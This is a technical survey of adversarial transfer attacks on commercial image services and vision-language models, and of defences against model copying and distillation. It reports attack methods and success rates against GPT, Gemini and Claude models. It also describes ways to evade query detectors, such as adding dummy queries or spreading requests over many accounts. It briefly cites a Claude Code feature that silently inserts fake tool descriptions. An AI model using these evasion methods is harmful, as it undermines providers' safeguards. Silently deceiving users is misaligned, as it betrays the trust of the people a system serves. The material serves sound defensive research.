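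Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked a model that somebody else had trained. Clarifai, a company that sells image classification, disclosed neither its network nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. The researchers didn't query it to train a surrogate. They built 400 altered pictures on public ImageNet networks, half of them on VGG-16 alone and half on an ensemble of four networks, and submitted the results. Most of the untargeted pictures fooled Clarifai. The targeted ones gave these results:

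| Surrogate | Labels unrelated to the picture | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

The researchers judged by eye whether a label was close. For instance, Clarifai's labels for a picture of a dog sled altered towards "rosehip" included "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The alterations were large, averaging a root-mean-square change per pixel of about 24 out of 255 for VGG-16 and 31 for the ensemble. A limit of 16/255, common in later work, would rule out changes of that size. The ensemble's pictures were also altered more, so its advantage may not come entirely from using more surrogates.

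### Deciding when a service is wrong

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, attacking the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. One task was to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes, and the other was to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Google doesn't offer the second function, so they tested only the other three services on it.

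Mao and colleagues used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. Of these, 162 came from crossing three ResNet depths (18, 34 and 50 layers), pretraining or no pretraining, three ways of preparing the training data, and nine attacks. The rest used other architectures. Applying every combination to the same 200 pictures produced 36,000 adversarial examples for each task. The L-infinity limit was 0.1, or about 25/255, which leaves faint but noticeable noise, so they describe the experiment as a stress test.

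A laboratory classifier gives one label from a known list, but these services return several. Amazon's service labelled an unaltered picture of a baseball "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). Because a test that looked only at the top label would count this as a mistake, Mao and colleagues accepted any correct label above a confidence threshold. They set the threshold at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose services give lower scores even to correct labels.

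The services also use different labels from ImageNet. A service might label a picture from the class "weapon" as "gun" or "knife". For each class and service, the researchers read the answers to unaltered pictures and listed the labels they considered correct. Accepting more labels makes attacks look weaker. If "sports" is acceptable for a baseball, an attack that removes "baseball" but leaves "sports" counts as a failure.

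They then measured the misclassification rate, which is the share of altered pictures that no longer received any acceptable label, and the matching rate, which is the share that received a label for the wrong class the surrogate had chosen. A picture can count towards the matching rate but not the misclassification rate, because a service may return the right and wrong labels together.

These are the average rates for the ResNet surrogates:

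| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women labelled men | Men labelled women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the companies, because their services use different thresholds and label lists. The rates also include any pictures that a service would have mislabelled without an attack, which matters most for the lowest rates.

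The averages describe an attacker who picks a surrogate and an attack at random, and a better choice makes the attack much more successful. In a separate experiment with VGG surrogates, the researchers estimated how much each service, attack and network depth contributed to the misclassification rate. Adding their estimates for a VGG-16 and a single gradient-sign step gives rates of about 45% for Google, 42% for Baidu, 30% for Alibaba and 29% for Amazon. These figures are rough because the sum assumes that the contributions don't affect one another, but a provider should plan for rates like these rather than the averages.

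### Where commercial services differed from laboratory targets

Some laboratory findings held up. One gradient-sign step beat ten-step PGD by 7 percentage points on objects, and attacks designed to find the smallest possible alteration did worst. Three others did not:

No network architecture was consistently the best one for building adversarial examples against the four services. An earlier laboratory study had found that examples built on VGG networks transferred well to every target, while those built on other networks rarely transferred outside their own architecture family.

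**Depth.** Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates generally work better. Mao and colleagues report that a medium depth is best, but their evidence is mixed. VGG-16 beat the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 and the deeper VGG-19 by about 8 percentage points. However, the three ResNets did equally well on objects, and the shallowest did best on faces. ResNet-34 beat the shallower and deeper ResNets only against a VGG-16 on the researchers' own computer. VGG-16's advantage could also be specific to the particular network they trained, since they don't report repeating the training. A tester should try several depths rather than assume a medium one is best.

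Researchers usually fix the L-infinity norm of an alteration, but in tests by Mao and colleagues the L2 norm predicted success much better. Its correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for L-infinity. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by exactly 0.1, which gives the largest L2 norm possible under an L-infinity limit of 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 such patterns per picture, stopping if one fooled the surrogate. These patterns, made without any gradient, produced misclassification rates of 39.1% for Google, 36.7% for Baidu, 25.4% for Alibaba and 16.5% for Amazon.

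Those rates are higher than the averages for the gradient-based attacks. The gradient sign method also moves almost every pixel by the full limit, which probably helps explain why it beat PGD. But heavy noise can cause misclassification without exploiting any weakness the classifier shares with the surrogate. A test at this limit therefore needs a comparison with random noise of the same L2 norm. Otherwise, some of the errors attributed to transfer may be ones that noise alone would cause.

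Pretraining the surrogate had small and inconsistent effects. On objects it lowered the misclassification rate and raised the matching rate, each by about 2 percentage points, while on faces it helped with both. Pictures that the surrogate misclassified even before alteration transferred more often, so a provider can make its test harder by including pictures that are difficult to classify.

### Why another study reported over 90%

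*Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classification Service* (Goodman, 2020) reported an attack that fooled services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai more than 90% of the time, with only two queries per picture. The surrogate was a public ResNet-152 with a retrained final layer. The attack changes the label and also pushes the features computed by the last convolutional layer away from the original picture's. Goodman reasoned that many services build on the same public networks, so damage to those features should carry over.

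Goodman measured picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/*M*) decibels, where *M* is the mean squared change per pixel value. A higher figure means a smaller change. The experiment differed from that of Mao and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Goodman | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 cats | 200 objects in ten classes, 200 faces |
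| Attack | One method designed for transfer | Average over many methods, including weak ones |
| Alteration | Steps of 1 to 8 out of 255, PSNR above 20 | At most about 25 out of 255 in total |
| Success | Top label is not "cat" | No acceptable label above the threshold |

A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 25.5 out of 255, so both experiments allowed changes of roughly the same maximum size. But success in Goodman's test rose with the step size, and the headline rate comes from the larger steps, while the averages of Mao and colleagues include attacks designed to change the picture as little as possible.

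The success criterion probably made a large difference too. If a service gives "animal" 90% and "cat" 88%, it counts as fooled under Goodman's definition but not under the other. Microsoft's service also labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats correctly, so submitting the images unchanged would have given a 42% success rate. If it mislabelled 90 of the altered cats, including those 42, the attack would have fooled it on 48 of the 58 cats it could recognise, or 83%.

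In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) tested noise, rotation and conversion to a single colour, all without a surrogate. It reported success rates of about 100% against Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about 50% against Amazon. Because such simple edits work so often, a rate above 90% is weak evidence that the surrogate contributed much. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Xin and colleagues, 2020) repeats the figure of over 90% from the same experiment as before, so it isn't independent confirmation.

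### How preparing a picture can weaken an attack

Services usually process an uploaded picture before passing it to their network. A face recognition system, for example, finds the face, then crops, aligns and resizes it. A network turns the result into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the lists for known faces. An attacker who doesn't know how the system crops a face may place the alteration slightly wrong.

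Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated the effect of preprocessing by giving the attacker the target's exact recognition network, ArcFace, and varying only the preprocessing. They ran three attacks on 3,000 pictures of 300 celebrities, with stated perturbation limits of 8 or 12 out of 255. An attack succeeded if the system no longer matched the altered picture to another picture of the same person. They set the matching threshold so that the system would accept 5% of pairs of different people.

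When the attacker and the system used the same program to find the face, all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. With different programs, the rate fell as low as 22%. These results are for LowKey, one of the three attacks:

| Face detector used for the attack | Face detector used by the system | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | 100% |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | 99% |
| MTCNN | Dlib | 96% |
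| MTCNN | OpenCV | 66% |
| CenterFace | OpenCV | 22% |

How the picture was shrunk generally mattered little. Altering a picture can shift the area that the detector picks out, which weakened two of the three attacks even when both sides used the same detector.

This defence is unreliable because an attacker can allow for several possible crops while building the alteration, which raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. The experiment used open-source parts, not a commercial service. The reported picture quality, an average PSNR of about 12.5, doesn't fit the stated limits, which guarantee at least 26. Either the alterations were larger than stated or the researchers calculated the PSNR differently.

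### Altered pictures and vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question, and reply in ordinary sentences. They have no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong description. Most of the attacks are targeted, meaning they alter a picture so that the model describes it as if it were a different one. The surrogates are usually public networks such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

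*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 for a method called M-Attack. In one comparison of surrogates, the same paper gives 85% for GPT-4o and 76% for Google's Gemini 2.0. It also counts how often the descriptions contained keywords from the target picture, by three increasingly strict standards:

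| Standard | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 70% | 65% | 23% |
| Middle | 43% | 46% | 16% |
| Strictest | 14% | 5% | 3% |

The models' descriptions of the altered picture often matched the target picture in general but rarely included every detail. A vague misdescription may be enough to get a banned picture past a filter, but planting a particular false fact requires much more. The attack was far less effective on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 than on the other two models.

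*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents a successor, M-Attack-V2, and tests it against GPT-5, Claude 4.0 with extended reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with perturbation limits of 8 and 16 out of 255. The attack failed on some pictures with all three models, and tended to succeed when the target picture had a neat, central subject. A test set full of such target pictures would therefore raise the success rate. At the larger limit, participants identified about 32% of the altered pictures as altered. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture, flagged the centre of one altered picture as uncertain and inspected it, but its final description was still close to the attacker's target.

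*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports the highest recent success rates. Its method, VISTA, covers parts of a picture, asks a vision-language model to describe what remains, and uses the changes in the answers to find which areas matter. It then uses an ensemble of surrogate models to concentrate the alteration in those areas. An attack succeeds if the target model's description matches the target picture and not the original. Against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate reached 97% when the attacker questioned the target model itself, and 93% when the attacker questioned only an open model and sent the target model only the finished picture. The PSNR stayed above 30 dB, which means a root-mean-square change of less than about 8 out of 255. Both rates are the best results reported, so they don't apply equally to all three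 models.

Other tests were less successful:

- *ADVEDM* (2025) tried to change what models reported about chosen objects in 100 photographs, with a limit of 16/255. Against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, the success rates of its two methods fell by roughly 20% and 30% compared with attacks by someone who knew part of the target.
- *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones. For its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, it therefore strengthened every attack with several surrogates and random input transformations.
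- *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered 1,000 pictures together with their captions and asked models whether the two matched. An attack called SGA succeeded on about 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1 nano and mini, but on only 33% with GPT-5 nano and 47% with GPT-5 mini. Because the attack also changed the captions, these figures don't measure altered pictures alone.

*One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) shows a few altered cat images that GPT-4V classified as dogs. These examples prove that transfer to GPT-4V was possible, but they don't show how often it happened.

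By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude 5 models had succeeded all of these models. The attack's lower success rate against GPT-5 than against GPT-4.1 in the caption test suggests that a newer model can resist an old attack better, but VISTA's later results against GPT-5 show that a different attack can still do well. The two tests used different versions of GPT-5 and different tasks, so they don't show whether attacks or models are improving faster.

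### Testing a service that changes without notice

A successful attack on a hidden target is easier to interpret than a failed one. If an altered picture fools a service and the original does not, the service had that weakness on the day of the test. A failure could mean that the model resists the attack, that the surrogate was a poor match, or that the service cropped the picture in an unexpected way. In the experiment by Croft and colleagues, LowKey had success rates of 22% and 100% against the same recognition network. An outsider who saw only the lower figure could easily have mistaken the network for a resistant one.

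Changes in an attack's success rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose a service misclassifies 60 of 100 altered pictures in March but only 20 of the same pictures in June. The provider may have trained the model to resist such pictures, replaced it for unrelated reasons, or simply changed how it resizes uploads. Retesting the old pictures can reveal that something has changed, but a fair test of the June version needs new ones, because an attacker could build pictures that work better on it.

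Outside testers' results are easier to interpret if they record the date and exact model version, and submit each original picture in the same session as the altered one and a copy with random noise of the same size as the alteration. With a language model, they should repeat each request, because its answers can vary.

A provider can learn much more by running the same altered pictures through the whole service and then directly through the network, bypassing the cropping and resizing. If the pictures fool only the network, the service depends on preprocessing for protection, and an attacker may learn to account for it.

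## Limiting what each answer gives away

A provider can make its service harder to copy by returning less information with each answer or by making its answers slightly wrong. Withholding detail does little harm to honest customers, but an attacker can often build a good copy from labels alone. Altering answers can reduce the copy's quality more, but it also gives some customers worse answers.

### Rounding scores and returning only labels

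Rounding is the mildest option, and for simple models it hardly helps. An attacker can work out the weights of a logistic regression by solving equations. For the earlier example with true weights 1, −2 and 0.5, rounding gives:

| Input | True score | Two decimals | Recovered weight | One decimal | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.12 | −1.99 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
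| (0, 0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

For the input (1, 1, 1), the true model outputs 0.378, and the two copies output 0.376 and 0.280. All three classify the input as "no". Rounding removes more information when scores are close to 0 or 1. With two decimals, any total above about 5.3 gives a score of 1.00, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can mostly avoid such extreme scores.

The provider can go further and return only the top few classes, or just the label. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested labels alone as the extreme case, since rounded scores and top-few lists still reveal the label. The attacker used Knockoff Nets, which queries with borrowed photographs, and sent 50,000 queries. Hiding the scores lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 78.7%, but by up to 23.4 points on CUB-200, a collection of photographs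 of 200 bird species, from 65.1%. The number of classes probably explains the difference, because scores over 200 species show which birds look alike, while scores over CIFAR-10's ten very different classes add little to the label.

If a service returns only labels, customers can no longer use confidence scores to decide which cases a person should check. Withholding scores has little downside for a provider whose customers don't need them. It makes the model's parameters much harder to recover, but it can't be relied on to stop copying.

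### Choosing the most misleading scores

Orekondy and colleagues' own defence, prediction poisoning, alters the scores so that they teach the copy as little as possible. Let *g*ₖ be the direction in which the copy's weights would move if training raised its score for class *k*. Training on the scores *y* then moves the weights in the direction

*u*(*y*) = Σ *y*ₖ*g*ₖ.

The provider looks for altered scores *ỹ* that

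maximise the angle between *u*(*ỹ*) and *u*(*y*), subject to Σ |*ỹ*ₖ − *y*ₖ| ≤ δ.

The altered scores must still be non-negative and add up to 1. The limit δ sets how far they may differ from the original scores, and its largest meaningful value is 2. The provider doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it calculates the directions on a stand-in network. A network with random, untrained weights worked best.

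Suppose the copy has two weights and three classes, with directions (2, 0) for lighthouse, (−1, 1) for tower and (−1, −1) for ship. The true scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which move the weights in the direction (1.1, 0.1). The provider first considers putting all the confidence on a single class. Ship misleads most, because its direction is 140 degrees away from the true one. The provider then shifts the true scores towards "ship" until it reaches the limit:

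| δ | Lighthouse, tower, ship | Change in direction | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0° | Lighthouse |
| 0.36 | 0.56, 0.16, 0.28 | 15° | Lighthouse |
| 0.90 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 89° | Ship |

The customer and the attacker get the same label, which is right under the smaller limit and wrong under the larger one.

The experiments show the same trade-off. These are results against Knockoff Nets:

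| Target | Copy without defence | Copy with prediction poisoning | Loss in target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 69.8% | Under 1 point |
| CUB-200 birds | 65.1% | 41.9% | 2 points |

On the bird images, returning only labels reduced the copy's accuracy about as much as prediction poisoning did, without reducing the target's accuracy. Prediction poisoning did better on the digits. In one comparison there, random noise pushed the copy's accuracy below 70% only when it reduced the target's own accuracy to 56.4%.

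An attacker who suspects the scores are false can ignore them and train on the labels. When Orekondy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a version of the defence that never changed the top label lost almost all its effect. The full version, which sometimes returns a wrong label, still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points. Any lasting protection therefore came from wrong labels, which honest customers also receive. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) draws a similar conclusion about earlier defences of both kinds.

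Prediction poisoning also needs several gradient calculations for each answer. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) presents gradient redirection, a successor that misdirects the copy's training more strongly.

### Giving wrong answers only to unusual inputs

Adaptive misinformation tries to keep the wrong answers away from honest customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, start from the observation that an attacker without suitable data has to query with borrowed or invented inputs. The target is usually less confident about these than about the inputs it was built for. The defence therefore compares the target's top score *s* with a threshold *t* and returns a mixture of two sets of scores:

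*ỹ* = (1 − *a*) · *f*(*x*) + *a* · *w*(*x*), where *a* = 1/(1 + *e*^(1000(*s* − *t*))).

Here *f*(*x*) is the target's scores, and *w*(*x*) comes from a second network trained to give wrong answers. The factor of 1,000 makes the output change almost completely from one to the other at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a photograph with a top score of 0.91 gets the true answer and one with 0.89 gets a false one. The provider also trains the target to give low top scores to unrelated pictures.

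On Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flowers, the copy was only 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defenses lowered the target's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, so honest customers got roughly five times as many wrong answers. At milder settings, Kariyappa and Qureshi report reducing the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing the target's by less than half a percent. Even a drop of half a percentage point adds 5,000 mistakes per million requests, and these are likely to fall on customers with unusual inputs, such as a lighthouse photographed in fog.

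Training on labels alone didn't help an attacker who used borrowed photographs. It sometimes helped one who used Jacobian-based augmentation, and against that attacker the defence only matched prediction poisoning or did slightly better. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that attackers who know about the defence would need many more queries, but they did not test this. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) later reported a label-only attack on CIFAR-10 that could evade both adaptive misinformation and prediction poisoning. In that test, the strongest setting of adaptive misinformation lowered the target's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

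The defence also depends on the attacker having poor data, because the service gives true answers to anyone whose pictures resemble those of ordinary customers.

### Withholding log-probabilities and reasoning

Language-model services used to return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of individual tokens. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers restricted them because of extraction risks, such as the recovery of a final layer in 2024, and that few deployed models still offer them. The restriction blocks the most direct way to recover the model's weights and leaves less information for training a copy, though anyone can still train one on the text itself. It also prevents customers from using log-probabilities to spot doubtful answers.

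OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also show summaries instead of full reasoning traces, so customers can still follow the main steps. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested removing the reasoning altogether. The target was the open model Qwen3-14B, and the copy was a smaller Qwen model trained on the target's answers to 10,000 prompts. Removing the reasoning lowered the copy's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 67.8% to 31.4%. The copy's coding ability didn't suffer, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it.

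The drop in mathematics scores may overstate the protection. Jiang's copy started as a capable model, so training on bare answers may have taught it to stop working through problems without removing its ability to. Two other defences in the same study had little effect. Heavy paraphrasing left the copy slightly better at mathematics, at 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones would mislead the service's customers, yet it barely affected the copy's mathematics or code and lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

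Summaries reveal more than bare answers do. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tests summaries against attackers who train their copies further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the correct attempts. After this training, copies based on summaries did about as well as copies based on full traces. This held for an open model and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The copies had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not apply to large models or to long coding tasks.

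Summarising a model's reasoning still makes copying more work, and it can keep passwords the model has memorised from leaking through that reasoning. The summaries also have to withstand attempts to get the full trace. Anthropic described one developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests looking for a way around Anthropic's protections. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

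### Antidistillation sampling

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) leave the target's reasoning visible but change how it chooses tokens. They use a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's copy and make a second version of it that is slightly worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the worse version gives a token a higher probability than the original stand-in does, training on that token should make a copy worse at the task, so the target chooses such tokens more often.

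In symbols, let *q* be the stand-in's probability for a token, *q*′ the worse version's probability, and *h* the size of the change to its weights. Each token gets a bonus

*b* = (ln *q*′ − ln *q*)/*h*,

and the target picks tokens with probability proportional to *p*^(1/τ) · *e*^(λ*b*). Here *p* is the target's own probability, τ is the temperature, which controls how random its choices are, and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the target would choose "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40%. If λ*b* is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", the weights become 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 1.65 = 0.66. The target now picks "thus" about 64% of the time.

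Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter target and a copy from a different model family than the stand-in. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the target could keep 70% accuracy while training on its traces left the copy worse than before. Making the target's choices more random did the same damage to the copy only when the target's accuracy fell to 20%. The target scores about 87% without any defence, so even the better method lowered its accuracy by about 17 points.

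The tests of 2026 were less favourable. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared an ordinary attacker with an adaptive one who sent no extra queries. They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, product of experts, which blends the target's token probabilities with those of a small model. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, ordinary attacker | Copy, adaptive attacker | Time to generate |
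|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the ordinary attacker, antidistillation sampling lowered the copy's accuracy by 23 points and the target's by 5. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowered each by about 5 points, so customers lost as much accuracy as the attacker did and also waited almost three times as long. Product of experts did slightly better. It also kept the reasoning easier to check, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose judgments a person confirmed on a sample of 30 traces.

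Libon and colleagues found that how effective antidistillation sampling appears also depends on the query budget and the interface's features. An attacker with twice as many queries as prompts almost cancelled the defence's effect at the three mildest settings they tested. They suggest testing the defence against an attacker with at least as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the weakened service. Javaheri and colleagues found that further training closed nearly all the gap when the defence had reduced the target's performance by 10% or 30%. The defence's effect lasted only at a setting that reduced performance by 86%, which would make the service almost useless.

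Researchers are still proposing new versions. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces reduced a copy's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace to make the changes harder to notice. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style, and a paraphrasing program didn't undo the effect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should measure whether the reasoning stays fluent and usable, as well as whether the final answer is right. A provider considering any of these should ask how the copy performs after further training. Javaheri and colleagues say no earlier study of distillation attacks had measured this.

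### Altering answers for suspected distillers

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", to make distillation less rewarding. If a provider alters only the answers it gives to suspects, most customers are unaffected, so it can make stronger changes than it could impose on everyone. Altering answers secretly also has an advantage over banning accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, whereas a distiller who doesn't know that the answers are altered might carry on collecting them.

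Some form of silent alteration is already in commercial use. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which revealed a feature that adds descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions without telling the user.

Whether the advice is sound depends on how accurately the service detects distillers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 4,500 distillers and 9,950 honest customers, so more than two thirds of the accounts that get altered answers are honest. If altering answers lowers accuracy as much as antidistillation sampling did on GSM8K, a wrongly flagged company that submits 10,000 problems gets about 500 extra wrong answers. The company gets no warning, whereas a banned customer knows about the ban and can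 appeal.

Altering the answers sent to a suspected account can harm bystanders even when the suspicion is correct. Anthropic reported that intermediaries often use login details stolen from legitimate companies, so altered answers could reach those companies. One account it investigated belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Altered answers would also reach the Moonshot and DeepSeek users whose requests, according to Anthropic, those companies secretly passed to Claude.

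The benefit of altering answers is doubtful. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. Strong alterations are easier to notice, and the mild ones that Javaheri and colleagues tested lost their effect after further training. Alterations of intermediate strength may be useful, but nobody has shown any that work against a capable attacker. Most published tests use small models and mathematics problems.

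Shortening or withholding the reasoning for a suspected account does less harm than giving it false answers, because the customer can see what is missing. Anthropic asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign. Openly refusing requests in one sensitive field can also work. Anthropic said that safeguards interfered when Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, and that Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

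## Detecting and slowing attackers across requests and accounts

Copying a model or searching for an adversarial example usually takes many requests. A provider that records requests can look for series that honest customers rarely send, then refuse requests, close accounts or make further queries more expensive. Detection is difficult because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, and some honest customers send requests that look suspicious.

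### How PRADA tests a client's queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed a detector for copying attacks that generate their own inputs. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and they expected distances between an ordinary customer's pictures to do the same. Distances between generated inputs often don't, because the attacker makes new inputs by moving earlier ones a fixed distance. Jacobian-based augmentation, for example, changes every pixel of a digit by 0.1. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the new version lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one in the L2 norm, or less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Over hundreds of such queries, the distances cluster in a narrow range.

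PRADA handles each client separately:

1. The target classifies the new query *x*.
2. PRADA measures the distance from *x* to the client's stored queries with the same predicted class, and records the smallest distance.
3. It stores *x* for later comparisons only if that distance is above the class's average minus one standard deviation, so that near-repeats don't fill the memory.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest look normally distributed.
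5. It raises an alarm if the test statistic falls below a threshold.

The test is the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose statistic is

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*d*ᵢ − *m*)².

Here *d*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *m* is the mean, and the constants *a*ᵢ reflect the spacing expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 for bell-shaped data and falls as the data depart from that shape.

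Juuti and colleagues tried PRADA against the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues and Papernot and colleagues, and against two of their own. The targets classified handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The last four columns give the number of queries sent before the alarm:

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | Random directions | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
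| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after an attack switched from its starting inputs to calculated ones. The false-alarm rates are less informative, because the simulated customers were programs that sampled images from datasets. One test imitated a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The 0.94 threshold caused many false alarms in that test, which the 0.1% in the table leaves out. A provider with such customers would have to use the lower threshold, which misses one of the attacks.

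PRADA probably has much less signal to detect when an attacker queries with existing photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, because nobody has set the distances between them. Juuti and colleagues estimate that even an attacker who generates synthetic inputs could keep the test statistic above the alarm threshold by adding three to ten dummy queries for every real one. For one attack on the digit classifier, that meant adding 14,274 queries to the original 1,600, which would raise the bill from $1.60 to about $16 at $1 per 1,000 queries.

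The detector also assumes that one client sends all the attack's queries, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that enough separate clients would defeat it. PRADA's F1 score fell from 63.2% to zero when Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, spread the queries over 400 clients. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack queries caught. A provider therefore needs to group related accounts before applying such a test.

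### Looking for near-duplicate inputs

An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector based on this pattern. The detector is stateful because it stores earlier queries, whereas an ordinary filter checks each input alone.

The detector converts every picture into a list of 256 numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists for a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened versions. It then calculates the average distance from the new list to the 50 nearest lists from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and clears the account's history, and the provider can then close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures would be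 flagged if customers sent them in random order.

They ran two targeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, using hard labels. Both always succeeded in the end:

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean detections |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks set off the detector about once every 51 queries, which is the maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts collecting them again after each alarm. If a new account costs $7, the Boundary Attack's 288 accounts would cost about $2,000, compared with $15 for its queries.

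Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, removed the need to tie queries to an account. Their detector compares each picture with recent queries from everyone, which would be slow if done directly. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes on their server. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round the pixel values to coarser levels, which removes very small changes.
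2. Put the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash function, which produces unrelated outputs for different runs and is impractical to reverse. A secret value chosen by the provider goes into the calculation.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
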